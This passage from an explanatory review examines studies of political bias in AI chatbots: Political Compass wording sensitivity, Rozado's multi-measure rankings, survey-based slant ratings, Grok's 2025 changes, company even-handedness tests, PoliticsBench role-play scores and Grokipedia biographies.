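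Next the team changed only the opening question, using ten versions with the same meaning, such as "What is your opinion on" and "What is your view on". They also set the models to give the same reply every time to the same prompt, so chance could not explain any differences. GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) when asked how it "perceives" the statements and (−3.2, −4.4) when asked to "state your opinion", with the economic score first and both scales running from −10 to 10. That gap is larger than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements. For example, it agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

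In a more realistic test, the models wrote free text, such as a blog post, about each statement, though the prompt still required a clear stance. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice version to mostly disagreeing in free text on 19 statements, and never switched the other way. Two-thirds of the changes on economic statements moved it to the right, and 85% of the changes on social statements made it more libertarian.

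These percentages are less conclusive than they appear because they are based on only 19 changes: 4 of 6 on economic statements and 11 of 13 on social ones. All 19 were also from agreement to disagreement, so GPT-3.5 may simply disagree more when it writes essays. If a model already rejects most right-wing economic statements, most of the ones it still accepts are left-wing. Disagreeing more would therefore move it right on economics even if it didn't favor free markets any more than before.

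The results undermine exact positions on the chart, comparisons between models that differ by only a few points, and broad claims such as "ChatGPT is left-wing" that ignore how the question was put. Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting claims to a particular setting and showing that rewording the questions doesn't change the result.

GPT-3.5 and the Mistral model that the team tested alongside it stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings. This is weaker evidence of a libertarian leaning on the social axis, because disagreement is the libertarian answer to most of the statements. Under the scoring weights in the appendix to the 2023 study, a respondent who picked "disagree" for all 62 statements would land at about (−0.2, −2.4), just inside the left-libertarian quadrant, while one who always picked "agree" would land at (0.4, 2.4), in the opposite quadrant. But GPT-3.5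 did not disagree with everything. It had agreed with at least the 19 statements on which it later reversed itself, and its economic score was clearly further left than constant disagreement would produce.

### Does the test measure politics?

Besides instability, these tests have a problem with construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is said to measure. AI Snake Oil argued that nobody has clearly defined what an "opinion" is in a chatbot, so it is unclear what an opinion quiz measures.

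An experiment by Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), reported in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, gives the worry some support. They ran about 2,700 tests on four small open models and used analysis of variance, a statistical method that checks whether average scores differ between groups by more than chance. Technical settings, including the one that controls randomness, made almost no difference. Wording affected the scores, most clearly on the economic axis. Fine-tuning also affected them, and text with no political content shifted them about as often as political text did. Reading mathematical formulas would not be expected to change a person's views on taxes, so the quiz may be picking up changes in how a model responds to questions as well as any change in its politics. The models were much smaller than those behind the leading chatbots, and a statistically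 significant shift can be small.

Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, allowed models to avoid the question. They wrote 105 statements about American politics, asked for free-text responses, and had another model classify each response as one of four levels of agreement or as "prefer not to answer". GPT-3.5 avoided taking a stance 92.55% of the time, and a very small Llama model did so 55.02%. The team concluded that chatbots are much less ideological than earlier studies had claimed.

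Their data support the narrower conclusion that GPT-3.5 rarely took sides when it could avoid doing so. As for whether the remaining answers leaned left or right, the team found the standard models "balanced" because they scored between versions deliberately trained to be left-wing and right-wing, but a model can score between two extremes and still lean to one side. The study was a pilot, and GPT-3.5 was already old when the study appeared.

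### The argument from agreement

Thilo Hagendorff, who works on the ethics of AI, has replied to the critics of these tests that so many studies agree that the lean must be real. Agreement does count for something. How much depends on whether the studies could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose each study's result is the sum of three parts:

result = true lean + shared error + the study's own error

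Averaging many studies shrinks the errors specific to each one toward zero, because they tend to cancel out, but it doesn't reduce the error the studies share, however many are included.

The 12 Political Compass papers in the review by Röttger and colleagues are closer to one experiment repeated 12 times than to 12 independent findings. All of them tested some version of GPT-3.5, only five tested any other model, and most forced the model to choose an answer. Other early studies overlapped too. The second quiz that Motoki's team used as a check came from IDRlabs, the website behind six of Rozado's 15 tests.

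The findings do not all agree. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarized a re-test in which ChatGPT's answers were often close to neutral, especially in English. Wachter and colleagues cite a study in which language models put more weight than people usually do on moral values associated with conservatives.

Still, a shared error can explain the pattern only if it pushes answers to the left. Sensitivity to wording doesn't obviously do that, since it should scatter results in both directions. Hartmann's party comparison also supports Hagendorff's case, because it used different statements and a different scoring system, and its overall result held after rewording. But it used the same model family and forced choice as the rest. The agreement is therefore good evidence that GPT-3.5 usually picked left-leaning answers when researchers made it choose, but much weaker evidence about other models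 or about conversations without a forced choice.

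## Later studies that included Grok

Most of the evidence from 2023 came from OpenAI's models, so it couldn't show whether one company was responsible for the left lean. Grok is a good check on that because Musk promoted it as an answer to ChatGPT's politics, and xAI had strong reason to keep a left lean out of it. If Grok leans left anyway, a deliberate choice at OpenAI is a poor explanation for the pattern.

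### Grok's first scores

Grok reached paying subscribers of X, Musk's social network, on December 8, 2023. Within two weeks conservatives were complaining about it, Oremus reported in the Washington Post article *Elon Musk promised an anti-‘woke’ chatbot. It’s not going as planned*. The psychologist Jordan Peterson called it "near as woke" as ChatGPT. One user objected that Grok had answered "yes" when asked whether trans women are real women. Another objected to its accurate statement that vaccines don't cause autism.

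That month Rozado posted a chart from a two-axis political test that placed Grok somewhat further left than ChatGPT. Musk replied that the chart "exaggerates the situation", but that xAI was "taking immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral". He also doubted the test's accuracy, according to Business Insider. Rozado agreed that the chart put Grok further left than some of his other tests did. He told Oremus that Grok's resemblance to ChatGPT wasn't surprising, since both had probably learned from similar web text. Musk gave Peterson a similar explanation, complaining that the internet was "overrun with woke nonsense".

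Rozado's larger study, *The political preferences of LLMs*, dates from the same weeks. He gave 11 tests to 24 chatbots, including one he listed as "Twitter Grok (regular mode)", and ran each test ten times per chatbot, for 2,640 runs in all. Most of the chatbots, including Grok, scored left of center. On the Political Compass Test, they averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis.

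In Rozado's study, the five base models scored near the center, but these scores were unreliable and did not settle which stage of training produces the lean. The base models failed to give a usable answer 42% of the time. The program that sorted answers into the tests' categories agreed with Rozado's own reading on only 56% of a sample of the base models' answers, compared with 93% for chatbots. Rozado also suggested that other chatbots might have picked up ChatGPT's politics by being trained on text it wrote, but he doubted that this could explain all 24 results.

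Rozado used the study to answer Röttger's team, who had compared the Political Compass Test to a spinning arrow. Although he varied the wording of his prompts, a typical score changed by only about 8% between runs, which he argued was too consistent for that comparison to hold. But he drew a new wording at random for every question, so the effects of wording would largely cancel out within a single run. Röttger's team had kept one wording for a whole test, so those effects couldn't cancel out. Rozado's result supports a left lean on average, but it doesn't resolve the objection to exact scores.

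### Four measures combined

Rozado (2025) took the complaint about forced answers more seriously in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the Manhattan Institute. He tested 20 chatbots, including Grok Beta, using quizzes and three measures of free text.

The first measure compares vocabulary. Rozado searched the records of Congress from 2010 to 2022 for two-word phrases that one party uses much more than the other, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "illegal immigrants" for Republicans. He kept 1,000 for each party and counted them in the chatbots' writing:

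vocabulary score = *D*(chatbot, Democrats) − *D*(chatbot, Republicans)

*D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sources use the phrases in the same proportions and grows as they differ. A negative score means the chatbot writes more like a Democrat. When Rozado tried the method on 48 news outlets, the scores correlated at 0.80 with independent ratings of their bias. All 20 chatbots scored on the Democratic side. However, RightWingGPT, which he had trained to be conservative, scored only slightly Republican, so zero may not be the true center. Rozado suggested that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English.

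For the second measure, an OpenAI model labeled the chatbots' policy recommendations on 27 topics as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. For the third, the model labeled their descriptions of 290 politicians, judges and journalists as negative, neutral or positive, and Rozado compared the averages for left-wing and right-wing figures. The fourth was a set of three quizzes. To put the measures on a common scale, he subtracted the group's average from each score and divided by the standard deviation, then averaged the four results.

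Grok Beta ranked second least biased of the 20 chatbots but still had a moderate left tilt. The scale is relative to the other chatbots, so the rank doesn't show how far Grok was from neutrality. The least biased chatbot was a very small Google model, Gemma 1.1 2b, and the two most biased were Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash. A company-wide political choice can't easily explain why Google's models were at both ends of the ranking.

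In a later blog post, *New results of state of the art LLMs*, Rozado reported that Grok-3's average score on four quizzes was closer to the center than those of other leading models.

### How Americans rated the answers

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then had Americans compare pairs of answers without seeing the models' names. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 ratings by 10,007 people. According to Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025), the raters saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

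OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived lean, four times as strong as that of Google's models. xAI's models came second, among both Democrats and Republicans. Harrison gives results by company, so the ranking covers xAI's models together, not a particular version of Grok. Hall wrote in *AI’s Political Architecture*, on the newsletter freesystems, that Grok came out as the most left-leaning of all when the team repeated the survey with the major models available by late summer 2025.

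The researchers also told the models to take a neutral stance. The new answers more often used words such as "complex" and "sides", and people rated them as less slanted and of higher quality. The change in perceived slant was largest among Republicans. If one instruction can reduce perceived slant, a company that leaves the slant in place is in a sense choosing to keep it, even if nobody there put it in.

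Hall concedes that a perceived slant isn't always a real one, since people can see an accurate answer as partisan. This is less of a problem here because most of the questions are about values, such as whether to keep the death penalty, and because many Democrats perceived the slant too.

### Changes to Grok in 2025

Over the July 4 weekend in 2025, xAI added an instruction for Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. The same month, Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization. Musk called the answer "idiotic" and promised a fix by morning. The next day's version named low fertility, which eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* describes as one of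 Musk's frequent themes.

The New York Times put the same political questions to the May and July versions of Grok. According to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), more than half of the answers had moved right by July 11, especially on government and the economy, while about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. So xAI could push Grok to the right, but not on every subject at once. Musk blamed the training text, complaining that "The right doesn't write very much!" (quoted by Social Media Today).

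Around autumn 2025, Brookings tested the paid version of Grok with the prompts Rozado had used in 2024. Grok was the only mainstream chatbot that had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass Test. On Pew's quiz, it still came out as an "establishment liberal", the label ChatGPT had received in December 2022.

Brookings considered fine-tuning the most likely cause of the shift, but written instructions could also contribute. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) quotes a 2025 version of Grok's instructions that allows it to "ignore those user-imposed restrictions" when a subjective political question forces a format or a partisan answer. Forced-choice quizzes do this, so the instruction could change Grok's quiz scores without changing how it otherwise writes about politics.

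### Tests by the companies

In October 2025, OpenAI published its own evaluation, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). According to Axios's *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), the evaluation found 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in the company's earlier models, and most of the remaining bias appeared in response to emotionally charged prompts.

Anthropic compared its Claude models with rivals a month later. It used paired prompts, which ask for opposite sides of the same issue. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of one prompt asking the chatbot to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, and another asking it to argue that the act weakens it. A grading model scores whether the two replies are equally detailed and engaged. Separate scores cover refusals and whether the reply acknowledges opposing views. The test had 1,350 paired prompts,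 according to AiNews' *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude’s Political Even-Handedness*.

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The figure for Sonnet 4.5 comes from Fortune (2025), while Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) gives 95% for both Claude models.

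Anthropic had an interest in the result because it competes with the other four companies and the new federal purchasing rules made a reputation for neutrality valuable. Its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the replies. Anthropic had been training Claude to describe political views in terms their supporters would accept, so a model trained toward Anthropic's idea of fairness was grading the other companies' chatbots.

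As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether such an evasive reply counts as bias.

Hall objected to the whole practice, saying, "We don't let students grade their own exams." He added that models' ratings of political bias often differ from those of ordinary Americans. In Anthropic's favor, the company released the method so others could rerun it, and two rivals scored better than Claude.

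Grok's 96% score on paired prompts is consistent with the survey that rated it the most left-leaning model. A paired prompt tells the chatbot which side to argue, so Grok could write two equally good essays on the Affordable Care Act and still favor one side when the user doesn't specify one.

### PoliticsBench

In March 2026, Khetan and Khetan moved further from quizzes by testing eight models, including Grok 4.1, in 20 role-play scenarios with four stages each. In one scenario, the police install AI cameras to stop muggings, and a privacy group asks the model's character to sue. Crime then falls, but the character gets a warning for a minor infraction. Finally, the system falsely flags the character as a suspect. At each stage, the model writes its private thoughts and then its response.

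A Claude model then rated the responses from 0 to 20 on ten traits. Five of them, such as egalitarianism, count as left-wing, and five, such as deference to authority, count as right-wing:

score = *w*₁(*t*₁ − 10) + *w*₂(*t*₂ − 10) + … + *w*₁₀(*t*₁₀ − 10)

Each *t* is a trait rating and each *w* is its weight, positive for left-wing traits and negative for right-wing ones. The scale runs from −100 (right) to 100 (left). Seven models averaged between about 25 and 39. Grok averaged −7.81, with a standard deviation of 30.83 across the 20 scenarios. The standard error is 30.83/√20, or about 6.9, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −22.24 to 6.62. The interval includes zero, so the data don't establish that Grok leans right.

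The paper also gives Grok a score of −22.7, without explaining how it was calculated. The other figure, −7.81, is the average over all scenarios and stages, and putting Grok's published trait ratings into the formula reproduces it to within rounding. The −22.7 isn't the average for a single stage either, since the shifts the paper reports between stages mean those averages should run from about −2 to −11. It may be left over from an earlier calculation, and −7.81 is the figure to use.

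Much of Grok's distance from the center comes from its tone. "Moral certainty", meaning confident moral judgments, counts as a right-wing trait, and Grok scored 17.57 on it against an average of 11.20 for the eight models. If Grok had scored the average on that trait, its total would be about −1.4. That is still far from the other seven models, largely because Grok rated low on egalitarianism and high on individual responsibility.

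Grok also leaned left in some scenarios and right in others. It opposed the police cameras, and its ratings there work out to about 18 points on the left. But it also opposed a $25 minimum wage and preferred nuclear power to a carbon tax. In a scenario set in a church, Grok took on a Christian's point of view, so some of its score may reflect the characters it was playing.

### Thirty-word answers

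In June 2026 Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, tested newer models for the Washington Post. He took the questions from the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall but limited answers to 30 words. A reporter checked each one for left-leaning and right-leaning arguments. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the versions and the shares of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments:

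| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya, from Gab | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Grok gave more wholly right-leaning answers than any other model, but even more of its answers were wholly left-leaning. Anthropic objected that the test didn't reflect normal use, in which Claude has more room for context. The test's length limit may well have pushed models toward one-sided answers, but Gemini gave both sides 93% of the time under the same limit. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the findings.

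Grok gave only right-leaning arguments on transgender rights, though the December 2023 version had annoyed conservatives on the same subject. Because the arguments matched Musk's public views, The Decoder took them as a sign of deliberate intervention. That is plausible given the overnight edit of 2025, but one topic is weak evidence for it.

### Grokipedia

xAI's model also writes an encyclopedia, Grokipedia, which launched in October 2025 as a supposedly less biased alternative to Wikipedia. Its articles show what the model writes when nobody has asked for its opinion. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared biographies of American politicians on the two sites, 1,162 of them in February 2026 and 1,614 in November.

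They ran every sentence through a classifier, a program that estimates how likely the author is to support conservatives and how likely the author is to support liberals. A biography's lean is its average conservative probability minus its average liberal probability. In February, 89% of Republicans' biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, by an average of 0.126. About half of Democrats' biographies did, and the average shift was 0.001.

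That looks like favoritism toward Republicans, but the politicians' voting records point to another explanation. For 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, the team used DW-NOMINATE, a score computed from roll-call votes that runs from about −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). The shift from Wikipedia to Grokipedia followed a line:

shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × (DW-NOMINATE score)

A conservative at 0.5 moves right by about 0.18, and a liberal at −0.5 moves left by about 0.05. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia moves politicians on both sides further from the center instead of favoring a party. It may be describing each politician the way that politician's supporters would. Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money showed no clear extra shift.

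The intercept of 0.067 matters more than the paper's conclusion suggests. On the fitted line, the biography of a politician at the exact center still shifts right, and a Democrat's biography shifts left only if the Democrat scores below about −0.3. Grokipedia's biographies are therefore more polarized than Wikipedia's and somewhat further right on average.

The classifier can't reliably distinguish support for a position from a description of it. In a sentence about an abortion law signed by Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, Grokipedia calls him "a longstanding pro-life advocate." The classifier labeled the sentence's author a supporter of conservatives with near certainty, but the phrase could just describe DeWine's record. Koch and Posztos also didn't test whether another company's model would write the biographies the same way.

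### Changed model or changed method

The best evidence that Grok itself changed comes from the Times, which asked it the same questions in May and July 2025. Brookings's comparison with Rozado's 2024 results is nearly as good because both used the same quiz and prompts, although Rozado averaged ten runs and Brookings took the most common of three answers. Both comparisons found that Grok had moved to the right, but neither can show whether retraining or new instructions caused the shift.

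Brookings tested the same chatbot both times, so the method alone explains why it found Grok further right on one quiz and an "establishment liberal" on another. Method also explains most of the gap between Grok's 96% for even-handedness and its place as the most left-leaning model in Hall's survey a few months earlier, since only one of those tests assigned a side. Results differed even more for Gab's Arya, which was the most conservative chatbot on the Brookings quizzes but gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones in the Post's free-text test. Gab may have changed the model between the two tests, but it had little reason to move it left.

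In other comparisons, both the Grok version and the task changed, so the differing results don't show that Grok's political leaning shifted back and forth. Grok Beta was among the least biased models in Rozado's combined ranking of January 2025, but four months later Americans rated xAI's models as the second most slanted. Grok 4.1 averaged slightly right of center in role-play, while Grok 4.3 leaned left in 30-word answers.
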